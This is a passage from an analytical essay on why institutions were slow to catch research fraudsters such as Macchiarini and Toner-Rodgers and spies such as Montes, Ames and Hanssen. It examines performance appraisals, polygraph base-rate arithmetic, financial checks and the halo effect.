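Karolinska Institutet (KI) asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor at Uppsala University, to investigate. In May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Macchiarini and his co-authors replied with more than 1,000 pages of comments and documents, and in August KI's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, cleared Macchiarini. Karolinska Institutet (2015) said that Gerdin had lacked important data on two of the patients, and that the new documents supported the published account on the crucial points.

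Hamsten never asked Gerdin what he thought of the new evidence, though such evidence can be a good reason to overrule an investigator. Karolinska Institutet also appears not to have given Gerdin everything he requested. Gerdin reviewed the new documents on his own initiative and told Hamsten in December that his conclusion stood, according to the institute's timeline of the affair, *The Macchiarini case*.

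In January 2016 Swedish television showed *The Experiment*, a three-part documentary about the patients. KI had received Gerdin's finding of misconduct eight months earlier, but now viewers could see what had happened to them, and KI could no longer settle the matter privately. Hamsten resigned within a month of the broadcast, and KI dismissed Macchiarini in March.

A new investigation reversed the 2015 decision. Karolinska Institutet said in *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018) that six articles contained "fabricated and distorted descriptions" of the patients' conditions. It held seven of the 43 authors responsible for misconduct, blamed 31 others less severely and cleared five.

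One of the seven was among the doctors who had complained. KI argued that reporting a false paper does not excuse an author for putting his name to it. The principle is defensible, but it could discourage other co-authors from coming forward, and they are often the only people who can compare a paper with the records.

The criminal case was about the operations, and it took even longer. Prosecutors closed it in 2017 and reopened it the next year. In 2022 a district court convicted Macchiarini on one count of causing bodily harm and gave him a suspended sentence. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) then found him guilty of gross assault against all three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The judges accepted that he had hoped his method would work, but found that he had understood the risk of injury and suffering and been indifferent to it. *The Clinic surgeon known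 as Doctor Mort is already serving sentence* (Llimós and Maideu, 2025) reports that he entered a prison in Catalonia in September 2024.

### Toner-Rodgers: a company that readers could not contact

In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers, a second-year PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an American company with more than 1,000 researchers that introduced an AI tool for inventing materials. Researchers with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data*.

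Economists badly wanted this kind of evidence, and the paper offered it in precise figures from a real laboratory. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* reports that the work "floored" professors in the field and that MIT promoted it. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings, according to Futurism. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to a leading economics journal, but no journal had published it.

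The paper did not name the company, so readers could not tell whether its data set was confidential or did not exist. The omission was not suspicious in itself, because economists often promise firms anonymity in return for data.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to the university. MIT held a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. According to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university had told him to withdraw the paper from the preprint server arXiv. When he did not, MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn.

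MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws. In its statement, it did not explain what was wrong with the data or how the data came about, so there is much less public evidence than in the other three cases. The statement is still damning, because two of the people who publicly rejected the paper had once helped its author.

The privacy rules also had a drawback, because people kept using the paper between February and May. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* includes, among its documents on the case, a report on AI and work that the Congressional Research Service published on 27 March. Acemoglu and Autor said they had spoken out because the paper was influencing discussions of AI even though no journal had accepted it.

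### How quickly did science correct itself?

Scientists often say that their field corrects itself, because others will test an important claim and discard it if it is false. In each of these cases the truth did come out, but it took between six months and about seven years:

| Case | Who held the evidence | How suspicion arose | First acclaimed or false work to official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
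| Schön | Schön, who deleted most of it | Physicists compared published graphs | 2 years 7 months |
| Stapel | Stapel | Young colleagues reported him | About 7 years |
| Macchiarini's synthetic windpipes | The hospital, in its medical records | Doctors compared the papers with the records | 6 years 7 months |
| Toner-Rodgers | Toner-Rodgers, as far as readers could tell | Senior economists came to doubt the data | 6 months |

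Peer review exposed none of them, and failed replications were never decisive. Repeating Macchiarini's work would have meant operating on more patients. In psychology, chance or a slightly different group of volunteers can explain a failed replication. Readers can test published numbers for signs of fabrication, as they did with the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, but they cannot test a written statement that a patient is breathing well in the same way.

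Replication might eventually have exposed Schön and Stapel, and unlike an inquiry, it doesn't require anyone to make an accusation. But asking to see the evidence is much faster. After the complaints about Stapel, Tilburg's committee took about two months to report that at least 30 of his papers rested on invented data. The committee on Schön took four months. At KI, four years passed between the first complaints about Macchiarini and the university's decision on the six articles.

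Part of the reason is who made the decision. The committee on Schön, which had a chairman from Stanford University and mostly outside members, reached its own verdict, and Bell Labs published it. Gerdin could only advise the vice-chancellor of KI, which had a stake in the answer because it had cited the transplants as research successes when it reported on its use of research funds. Tilburg and MIT also had reputations to protect, but they acted within months, so an institution's interest in a star does not always determine the outcome.

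A faster inquiry at KI would not have saved the three patients in Stockholm, because the hospital had stopped the transplants before anyone complained. An independent doctor might have saved them by examining the first patient in November 2011 and reporting to the people planning the next operation. Macchiarini and his colleagues also gave synthetic windpipes to five patients in Russia. Four of them died, according to Swedish media reports cited by The Local. The Local adds that nobody has directly linked the deaths in Sweden to the surgery, although Asplund's inquiry described severe complications from the first patient's windpipe.

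Correcting the published record takes even longer. KI found misconduct in a 2015 *Respiration* paper in January 2018, but the journal's editors first refused to retract it and changed their minds only in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Five years after saying it won't retract Macchiarini paper, journal does so* (2023). The Lancet retracted the report of the Barcelona operation in October 2023, 15 years after publishing it. In the meantime, other researchers had built on it. *A Retraction of the Review Article*, by Thierry Berney, withdrew a 2012 review from *Transplant International* because Macchiarini and his co-authors had cited the Barcelona report as proof that the method worked, knowing that the report contained falsified data.

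Murray and Wilmshurst (2026), in *UCL's Research Misconduct Network*, argue that the Barcelona report led to later operations that killed patients, and that editors have retracted only a fraction of the false papers that followed from it. Both have campaigned on the case, and their first claim is hard to prove for any particular patient. But the report helped make Macchiarini famous, and KI might never have hired him without it.

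In July 2025 they asked the publisher Elsevier to retract two more papers on the Barcelona work. One, from 2009, described a careful plan with animal tests before the first human operation. Wilmshurst says those tests never took place. More than a year later, Elsevier said it would "soon investigate", according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers*.

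## Were long-serving spies star employees?

Not all long-serving spies were star employees. Ana Montes was one, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) admired her for work she had really done, whereas Schön and Macchiarini built their reputations on false results. But Aldrich Ames of the CIA was often drunk at work, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI was such a poor manager that his superiors eventually moved him to a job with no staff to manage. According to the official reviews, each man did more damage than any other spy in his agency's history.

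### Montes: good work as a route to secrets

Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in December 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and angry about American policy in Nicaragua. She made a secret trip to Cuba the following March and joined the DIA in September, so she was already a Cuban agent when she wrote her first report there.

Her record at the agency can't explain how she got in. She had been there for less than a year when a background investigation in 1986 raised doubts about her honesty. Officials could not agree whether this was a security matter or a personnel matter, and she kept her clearance.

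The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that managers turned to Ana Montes whenever a tough job came up. They promoted her quickly in her first three years and consistently gave her the highest marks from 1990 to 1994. She won a place on an Exceptional Analyst Program in 1992 and took over the Cuba account in February 1993. George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, later presented her with a Certificate of Distinction, one of the intelligence community's highest awards. After her arrest, she said she had found the awards somewhat embarrassing.

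Many defence officials thought of her as "Ms. Cuba", but analysts and managers at other agencies rated her less highly. Some found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America, and colleagues called her "la otra", the outsider, behind her back. She also went more than ten years without a promotion after December 1988.

Montes memorised secrets instead of taking documents home, searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job, and told the Cubans she would not seek information outside her work. These limits made her hard to catch, but she could betray only what her job gave her access to, so she had to earn more responsibility to give Cuba more.

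Ana Montes's reputation as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) helped her gain access to secrets while she spied for Cuba. In February 1996 Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Florida. The DIA called Montes in the next morning, and she spent about two weeks as the Cuba expert on a Pentagon task force dealing with the crisis. From 1997 the agency admitted her to several programmes so sensitive that each had its own access list. In November 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which advises senior policy makers, approved her for a research fellowship, the first for anyone from the DIA. By then the FBI was investigating her. After the attacks of September 2001, she was due to join a team supporting the war in Afghanistan, and the agency's director insisted on settling her case before the bombing began.

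So good work did widen her access, though probably by less than this list suggests. Any competent analyst on the Cuba account would have seen most of the same reports, because the job required them. Excellence mattered more for getting that account, which she had sought, and for invitations such as the task force and the fellowship.

### Accurate reports can still be slanted

It is unclear whether Montes also used her reports to help Cuba. She told investigators that she tried very hard not to write anything she couldn't support with the available intelligence. This is only her own account, but it is plausible because her colleagues could read the same intelligence and might have noticed a false claim.

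An analyst can follow that rule and still mislead. Suppose ten equally reliable reports bear on whether a country is preparing for war, five alarming and five reassuring. An analyst who cites all five reassuring reports and only one alarming one has written nothing false, and a reviewer who checks each statement against its source will approve all six. To find the slant, the reviewer has to read the four missing reports, which means redoing much of the analyst's work.

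Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell disloyalty from an honest opinion. One of Montes's supervisors knew that her politics leaned left but never questioned her loyalty. A coworker did question it in 1996. The day before Cuba shot down the aircraft, Montes had arranged for US officials to meet a delegation from a Washington think tank that had just toured the island. Soon after the attack, a think tank representative told the press that the American government shared the blame. The coworker suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated all of this, with Montes's help, to influence American opinion. A DIA investigator interviewed Montes and others who knew about the meeting but could not substantiate the allegation.

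The coworker was right to suspect her of disloyalty, but his theory about the meeting remains unproven. The inspectors' findings cover security, not the quality of her analysis, so they don't show whether she slanted it. She had a good reason not to, because with a reputation for bias she could have lost the access that made her valuable to Cuba.

### Philby and Rocha: promotion and a conservative manner

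Kim Philby is the classic British example of a spy with a brilliant career. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, soon after he left Cambridge. He hid his communism by joining a pro-German society and reporting on the Spanish Civil War from General Franco's side. In 1940 he entered British intelligence, where colleagues found him able and charming. Within a few years, some spoke of him as a future head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

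In 1944 MI6 put Kim Philby in charge of its new section for countering Soviet espionage. The next year Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to identify Soviet agents in British government service. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who was the obvious person to handle it. He warned Moscow and travelled slowly to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, the Soviets had taken Volkov away.

Philby got that post only partly through ability. In his memoir, *My Silent War*, he describes scheming on Soviet instructions to displace the colleague who had expected to get it. Philby had reason to make himself sound clever, but promotion in any organisation depends partly on office politics, and a spy may work harder at that than an honest rival.

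Manuel Rocha also rose high. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged with Secretly Acting* (December 2023) outlines his career and prosecutors' allegation that he was a Cuban agent by 1981, the year he joined the State Department. In 1994 he became a director on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, with special responsibility for Cuba. He then spent two years as a senior American diplomat in Havana and ended his diplomatic career as ambassador to Bolivia. From 2006 to 2012 he advised the commander of US forces in a region that includes Cuba. He later admitted his guilt, according to the University of Navarra's *Embajador de EEUU y espía para Cuba* (2024).

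These promotions suggest that Rocha did his job well, but they are weaker evidence than Montes's appraisals, because connections and polish can also help a diplomat rise. The Associated Press' *Red flags, missed clues* (2024) describes Rocha's bearing as aristocratic, "almost regal".

He also disguised his politics. The Day's *Ex-U.S. ambassador accused of being Cuba's secret agent since 1981* reports what he allegedly told an undercover FBI agent posing as his new Cuban contact. Cuban intelligence had asked him to lead a normal life, he said, so he had created a public reputation as "a right wing person". According to DW, he called this his "legend", the spy's word for an invented identity.

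The disguise seems to have worked. In 2006 a defector from the Cuban army told Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA operative, that Rocha was a spy. Rodríguez doubted the tip but passed it on. "No one believed him," Rodríguez later said, according to The Independent's *Key points of AP report into missed red flags*.

A strongly anti-communist manner is poor evidence of loyalty, because a communist spy has more reason than most people to adopt one. Suppose that about 1 in 1,000 diplomats is a Cuban agent, and that 60% of agents and 30% of loyal diplomats behave this way. A diplomat with this manner would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of being an agent. That wouldn't justify suspecting every conservative diplomat, but it was a mistake to treat Rocha's politics as a reason to dismiss a specific accusation.

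### Ames: one good posting

Ames spent 31 years at the CIA and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) traces both his ratings and his access:

| Years | Post | How managers rated him | What he could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–81 | New York | The highest ratings of his career | Two important Soviet sources |
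| 1981–83 | Mexico City | Increasingly weak | Soviet cases |
| 1983–85 | Soviet counterintelligence, headquarters | "Excellent" | CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide |
| 1986–89 | Rome | Mediocre to poor | Agents' true identities and plans for meeting them |
| 1989–90 | Soviet and East European Division, headquarters | Poor | At first, nearly all the division's operations in Western Europe |
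| 1990–91 | Counterintelligence Center | A poor performer on arrival | Data on American double agents |
| 1991–94 | Counternarcotics Center | Strong appraisals, but in the bottom sixth of his grade | Classified cables on his work computer |

By the end of Aldrich Ames's first overseas posting, in Turkey, his superiors had decided that he was unsuited to recruiting foreign agents and perhaps belonged at headquarters permanently. In New York he mostly handled sources who already worked for the CIA. He was good at it, and by 1981 he ranked near the top of his grade. He had also left a briefcase of secret papers on the subway on his way to meet a Soviet source. The FBI recovered it within hours, and he seems to have received only a verbal reprimand.

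In Mexico City, Ames drank heavily, recruited few sources and filed his accounts late. His supervisors refused to support him for a deputy chief's job elsewhere in Latin America. But in 1983 a former colleague from New York, by then a supervisor in the Soviet division, asked for Ames to join him at headquarters. The Mexico City supervisors did not object, although the new job was far more sensitive than the deputy chief's job. His new managers did not know about the drinking.

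That move gave Ames access to nearly all the CIA's Soviet sources. On 13 June 1985 he gave the Soviets documents identifying more than ten of the most important. The Soviet authorities executed ten of the agents lost in the affair.

Ames's strong record therefore did help him, but it was old. The supervisor who rated him at headquarters had also given him his top marks in New York, so the evidence for the two best periods of his career is largely one person's judgment. That supervisor may have been right both times, since Ames was better at desk work than at recruiting.

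After 1985, Ames's poor work often led to his transfer from one sensitive post to another. Headquarters told the Rome station that the Soviet division regarded him highly, though a senior officer in the division later said his colleagues had seen the transfer as a good way to get rid of a weak employee. One of his supervisors in Rome recalled him being drunk about three times a week, yet his superiors extended his posting by a year. In 1990 the chief of the Soviet division wanted him out, partly because of security concerns, and Ames found a place in the Counterintelligence Center. Its managers knew about his weak record and had heard doubts about his honesty, but they thought they could manage the risk. They gave him information that identified almost every double agent the United States controlled.

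In 31 years Ames never received an official reprimand. The committee blamed a culture in which an officer who had got through training, a polygraph and a posting abroad became a "member of the club", whose fitness nobody questioned again.

### Hanssen: forgotten with a computer

Hanssen spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) calls him "a mediocre agent" with strong technical skills and weak interpersonal ones. His evaluations were generally average to favourable.

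He did some good work early on. He designed a system for ranking cases by priority that the FBI still used in 2003. He also understood computers when few agents did, so the New York office had him manage its counterintelligence database. At headquarters he joined the Budget Unit, which saw secrets from the whole Intelligence Division because it had to justify the division's spending to Congress. He then moved to the Soviet Analytical Unit, where he learned about the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources. None of these jobs required him to recruit anyone or run an operation, which he would probably have done badly.

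In 1987 Hanssen returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit as a supervisor, and he later said the access made the post "overwhelmingly attractive". He received very favourable evaluations, though he produced little work. His supervisor thought him the "strangest person" he had ever worked with at the FBI. But Hanssen went to mass every day and spoke against communism, and he seemed nothing like a Soviet spy to his co-workers.

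He was also careless with secrets in ways that had little to do with his spying:

- Soon after returning to the unit, he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing. Colleagues tried informally to keep secrets from him, but the supervisor who heard about it made no record.
- While running a unit on economic espionage from 1992 to 1994, he broke into colleagues' computers and read secret files. He then reported this himself, as if he had been demonstrating a security flaw, and nobody questioned it.
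- In the same job, he told British intelligence about a highly sensitive investigation after FBI managers had decided not to.
- At the State Department, he tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer.

Nobody recorded Hanssen's security breaches in his personnel or security file. A new manager who read the files would have found no sign of trouble and taken each breach for his first. The inspectors thought he was plainly unfit to handle secrets, though they did not think the breaches proved he was a spy.

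His superiors did notice that he was a bad manager. He sat in his office listening to language tapes for hours, and the field offices complained that he rejected too many of their proposals. In 1994 they removed him from the unit, and in February 1995 they sent him to the State Department as the FBI's liaison officer. The job took no more than a few hours a day. Neither organisation supervised him, and nobody evaluated his work in six years. But the FBI gave him a computer connected to its case files, and he used it to read about the Bureau's most sensitive espionage investigations, including the one into his own spying.

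### Would stricter managers have stopped them?

Montes's excellent work protected her and gave her new access, and Philby's seems to have done the same for him. Ames and Hanssen depended more on their status as established officers and on managers who preferred to transfer problem employees. Rocha's rank and politics protected him. Five famous cases are too few to show whether spies are usually better or worse at their jobs than their colleagues.

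The appraisals were also poor evidence. At the Counternarcotics Center, Ames's managers wrote that he exceeded the standard for his work, while the annual review of everyone in his grade put him in the bottom sixth. If both judgments were right, at least five-sixths of his peers exceeded the standard too. A mark that nearly everyone receives does very little to identify competent officers, let alone loyal ones. The ranking was more informative because reviewers had to compare officers with one another.

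Taking secrets away from people who do poor work would have done nothing about Montes, and it would have come too late to prevent the worst of the damage Ames and Hanssen did. Ames gave up the CIA's best Soviet sources in June 1985, while he had an excellent rating. Hanssen identified two of the FBI's most important Soviet sources that October, when his career was still progressing normally. The policy would have removed Ames from his later posts and Hanssen from the State Department, and it might have saved some sources.

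## Why did polygraphs and background checks pass disloyal insiders?

Intelligence agencies do not have to judge loyalty from an officer's work. They can investigate her background and finances, and many of them also use the polygraph, popularly known as the lie detector. These checks look for disloyalty directly, so passing them should be better evidence than a good appraisal. But Ames and Montes passed the ones they faced, and Hanssen faced very few:

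| Spy | Polygraph tests while spying | Reinvestigations after the spying began | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Passed in 1986 and 1991 | 1991 | An inquiry began in 1989 and stalled |
| Montes | Passed | 1991 and 1996–97 | She said she would have refused payment |
| Hanssen | Never tested | 1996 | Never had to disclose them |

The DIA did not give applicants polygraph tests when Montes joined in 1985, and she knew it. She later beat the polygraph, according to a heading in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's review, but most of the text under that heading is redacted.

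### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from changes in them whether the person is lying. But no known response occurs only when people lie. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a research review by an expert committee of the National Research Council, explains that anxiety about the test can produce the same reactions as lying. Truthful people may also react like liars if others already believe they are guilty.

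Polygraph screening also relies on vaguer questions than an investigation does. An examiner investigating a missing document can ask, "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both people know what would make the answer true. In screening there is no known event, so the examiner has to ask something general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest officer who once said too much to her husband may not know how to answer, and may react whatever she says.

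The council estimated accuracy from 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, usually mock crimes in a laboratory. It concluded that such tests can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested have no training in evading them. Accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower.

### Ames's two tests

The CIA gave Ames a polygraph test on 2 May 1986, a year after he began selling secrets. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever approached him. He said that such approaches were part of his work and that he worried about being approached in Rome, his next posting. Any loyal officer in the Soviet division could have said the same, so such a general question was a poor test of loyalty. The examiner repeated the questions and judged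 him truthful.

The FBI reread Ames's polygraph charts in June 1993 and thought the examiner had never resolved one of his reactions. It also saw signs of deception in his answers about disclosing classified material. But the FBI strongly suspected Ames by then, and his charts might have looked less incriminating among other officers' charts. Some current and former examiners blamed how their colleagues had run the sessions rather than how they had read the charts.

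CIA investigators already had doubts about Ames's money before his second test, in April 1991, and wanted the test to look routine so that he would not learn of them. The CIA sent out the results of a new background investigation on the day of the test, too late for the examiner to use them. When the examiner asked whether he was concealing any financial difficulties, Ames said no and showed no sign of deception, perhaps because he was concealing wealth.

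Ames reacted to a polygraph question about hidden contacts with foreigners, and the examiner recorded the test as incomplete. Four days later a different examiner asked the question again, saw no reaction and passed him. The first examiner wrote in the file that they were "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Better examiners might have caught Ames, but they could not have solved the main problem with screening, which is arithmetical. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than polygraph screening is likely to achieve. An index of 0.90 means that if one randomly chosen liar and one randomly chosen truthful person take the test, the liar gets the more suspicious result 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50.

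The agency also has to choose a threshold, which is how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The table shows a sensitive threshold and a lenient one, and then applies the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty:

| People tested | Threshold | Guilty who fail | Innocent who fail | Chance that someone who fails is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees (10 spies) | Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
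| Employees (10 spies) | Lenient | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| Suspects (5,000 guilty) | Sensitive | 4,000 | About 800 | 83% |
| Suspects (5,000 guilty) | Lenient | 1,000 | About 20 | 98% |

At the sensitive threshold, 80% of guilty people and 16% of innocent people fail, so failing multiplies the odds of guilt by 5. This raises a suspect's odds from even to 5 to 1, but an employee who starts at 1 to 999 reaches only about 1 to 200. The test is equally accurate in both groups, but the agency has so many loyal employees that a 16% error rate produces far more false alarms than there are spies.

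To catch 8 spies while flagging only 8 loyal employees, a test could fail only 0.08% of loyal people, instead of 16%. The council found no technique that outperformed the polygraph, let alone by that much. It also calculated results for a test with a lower accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half the liars. A suspect who failed that test would have an 81% chance of being guilty, compared with 0.4% for an employee who failed.

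The lenient threshold gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but passing everybody without a test would be right for 99.9%. A pass is also weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

Agencies seem to have preferred lenient thresholds. Of the 8,784 counterintelligence tests that the Defense Department reported in 2001, only 290 produced significant reactions or useful information. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and its director said that fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. The National Research Council thought that Hanssen could well have passed three such tests in 15 years of spying. If each test had a 20% chance of catching him and the results were independent, he would have had a 51% chance of passing all three. If he tended to react the same way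 each time, his chances would have been higher.

A sensitive polygraph threshold can do a lot of damage to loyal staff. A commission on FBI security, led by the former FBI director William Webster, reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and effectively suspended the officers concerned, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI's counterintelligence managers asked for random polygraph tests, but their superiors refused, largely because of the risk of false positives. The objection was reasonable, but the FBI was also neglecting other checks that would have produced far fewer false positives.

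### The house that Ames bought with cash

In August 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Virginia, though his salary was less than $70,000. A colleague who knew about the lost Soviet agents reported the purchase that November. The colleague also knew that the family of Ames's Colombian wife, Rosario, was not rich.

The CIA assigned one investigator to look into Ames's finances, and he could find no record of a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury told him about three large cash transactions involving Ames. He then left for a two-month training course, and nobody did his job while he was away. When he came back, he had to pursue other leads. In December he asked for a background investigation and a polygraph test, which Ames went through the following spring.

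Several colleagues told the background investigators that Ames spent more than his salary could cover. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. A security officer concluded that none of this had counterintelligence implications. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife, Rosario, was prominent and had once donated land worth several million dollars. Ames had also passed his polygraph, and that autumn the investigators put the inquiry on hold.

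An earlier case may have made his story easier to believe. The same investigator had spent about a year on another employee, who had trouble with routine polygraph tests and spent far more than a CIA salary would allow. In that case, the money did come from a spouse's inheritance. The CIA still removed the employee from sensitive operations, and the inquiry occupied the only investigator working on the lost agents.

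Nobody asked Ames where he had got the money. He expected the question and had a notarised letter that described the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, so an interview alone might have achieved little. But his bank records would have contradicted the letter, as investigators discovered when they requested them in 1992. The CIA could legally have requested the records earlier, though officials in its Office of Security later said they had not known it had that power.

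The main advantage of financial evidence over a polygraph result is that investigators can check what it means. Unexplained wealth, like a polygraph result, is a poor sign of espionage by itself, since plenty of honest people marry into money or inherit it. But an investigator can trace the money and find out where it came from. Doctors can similarly follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

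Montes would probably have passed any financial check, but during a reinvestigation in 1991 she admitted to having given false information when she applied for her job. The official who reviewed her case thought she was apt to "twist the truth". The agency still renewed her access, because the lie was six years old and five colleagues and supervisors had spoken well of her. A few months later she requested her security file under the Privacy Act. The agency gave her all the investigative material, and she photographed it for the Cubans.

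### Hanssen's searches for his own name

Hanssen was reinvestigated only once in 25 years, in 1996. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the investigators mostly interviewed references he had chosen. They did not interview him, and they had no access to his personnel file or credit reports. The FBI later conceded that the investigators had found several warning signs and resolved none of them.

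The FBI never asked Hanssen for a financial disclosure form. He put much of the cash the KGB paid him into a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because no rule required him to pass it on. Hanssen later said that a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him more than any other security measure.

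The best evidence against Hanssen was in the FBI's own computers. While he was at the State Department, he regularly searched the Bureau's case files for his name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to check whether he was under investigation. The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed these records only after someone had alleged wrongdoing, and nobody had accused Hanssen.

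These searches could have been a far better test than a polygraph. Suppose that half of all spies repeatedly search for themselves, compared with 1 in 1,000 loyal employees. Among 10,000 employees with 10 spies, a review of the search records would pick out 5 spies and about 10 loyal people. Investigators could interview all 15 in a week or two, whereas the sensitive polygraph would leave them with 1,606 people to investigate. A loyal agent would also have no obvious reason to look up a Russian drop site, though he might search for his own name out of curiosity.

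### Deterrence and false confidence

A test that rarely detects spies may still discourage people from becoming spies. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value as a deterrent, though it found little research on what makes deterrence work. Ames said he might not have begun spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. The Department of Defense inspectors described four other spies who said they would not have applied for a job that required a polygraph. But all five had been caught, and some may have wanted to blame lax security for their choices.

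Polygraph tests also lead some people to confess. In 1983 the CIA officer Edward Lee Howard made damaging admissions during a test, and the agency dismissed him. But it had already told him about operations in Moscow to prepare him for a posting there. He grew bitter, and by 1985 he was apparently selling those secrets to the KGB. The test had correctly identified him as unsuitable, but only after he knew the secrets. This is a good argument for testing applicants before they learn any, when turning away an honest person by mistake also does the agency less harm.

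Both benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, but this belief becomes dangerous when security officials share it. The council found a widespread view in several agencies that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion, and warned that this could lead the agencies to relax other precautions. In 1991, for example, CIA investigators became less suspicious of Ames after he passed the test, even though they still could not explain his money.

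### What has changed since

After Hanssen's arrest the FBI added a polygraph test to its five-yearly reinvestigations, and by June 2003 it was also testing staff at random. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2007) found that a new Security Division had taken over reinvestigations and that one of its units recorded and investigated security violations, which the FBI had often ignored in Hanssen's case.

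The FBI still had no fully working central file of damaging information about its employees. Officers who interviewed an employee for a reinvestigation saw only the questionnaire the employee had filled in. Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst, had used his office computer to download and print 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines in three and a half months. He passed them to current and former Philippine officials before his arrest in 2005.

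The US government has since moved from periodic reinvestigations towards continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search the criminal, financial and other records of people who hold security clearances and alert security staff to anything new. This could have drawn attention to Ames's $13,000 cash deposit in 1985, more than four years before anyone asked the Treasury about him. But alerts help only if someone follows them up, and in 1990 the CIA did not act for months on three suspicious transactions it had on file.

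## Do organisations go easier on their best performers?

In 1991 Montes admitted that she had lied when she applied for her job, and the DIA renewed her access partly because five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her. Good work can help someone in this position because people may believe that such a good analyst must be honest, or may know that she isn't and excuse her because she is valuable. A manager who is mistaken about an employee needs better evidence, but if a manager already has enough evidence and would rather not act, somebody else should make the decision.

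### How a good impression spreads

The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality raise the ratings of unrelated ones. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, using ratings of military officers. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures for 137 aviation cadets. A correlation of 0 means two ratings are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly.

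| Qualities compared | Judges | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and physique | 1 | 0.51 |
| Intelligence and leadership | 1 | 0.58 |
| Intelligence and character | 1 | 0.64 |
| General ability as an officer and flying ability | 8 | 0.67 (average) |

The most relevant correlation is between intelligence and character. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a cadet rated in the top half for intelligence had about a 72% chance of also being rated in the top half for character, compared with 50% if the ratings were unrelated.

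But these correlations don't prove that the judge was biased, since the cleverer cadets may really have had better characters. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *The Halo Effect* (1977) that such correlations cannot even show that the effect exists. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to change people's overall impression of someone while keeping that person's other qualities the same.

They filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a strong accent, and showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of them. In the warm version, he said he enjoyed class discussion. In the cold one, he said he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

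On an 8-point scale, students who saw the warm version rated his likability at 5.48 on average, compared with 3.18 for those who saw the cold version. Most of the warm group also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

To check whether he had smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in the two versions. The silent films could not rule out a difference in his accent, so the finding about it is less secure.

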